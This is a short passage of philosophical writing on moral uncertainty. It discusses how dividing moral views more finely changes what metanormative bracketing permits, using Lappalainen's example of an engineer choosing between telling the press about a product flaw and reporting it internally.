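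How we divide up the views can also matter. Lappalainen imagines an engineer, Elena, who has found a dangerous flaw in a product and could either tell the press or report it internally. If she gives 60% of her weight to a slightly partial form of consequentialism and 40% to virtue ethics, metanormative bracketing permits both actions. If she describes the same values more finely, splitting the first view into an impartial and a partial half and the second into one that puts honesty first and one that puts loyalty first, it permits only one. The division could also determine the answer for a pause, which has serious moral arguments on both sides, unlike kicking a puppy, which is wrong however we divide the views.
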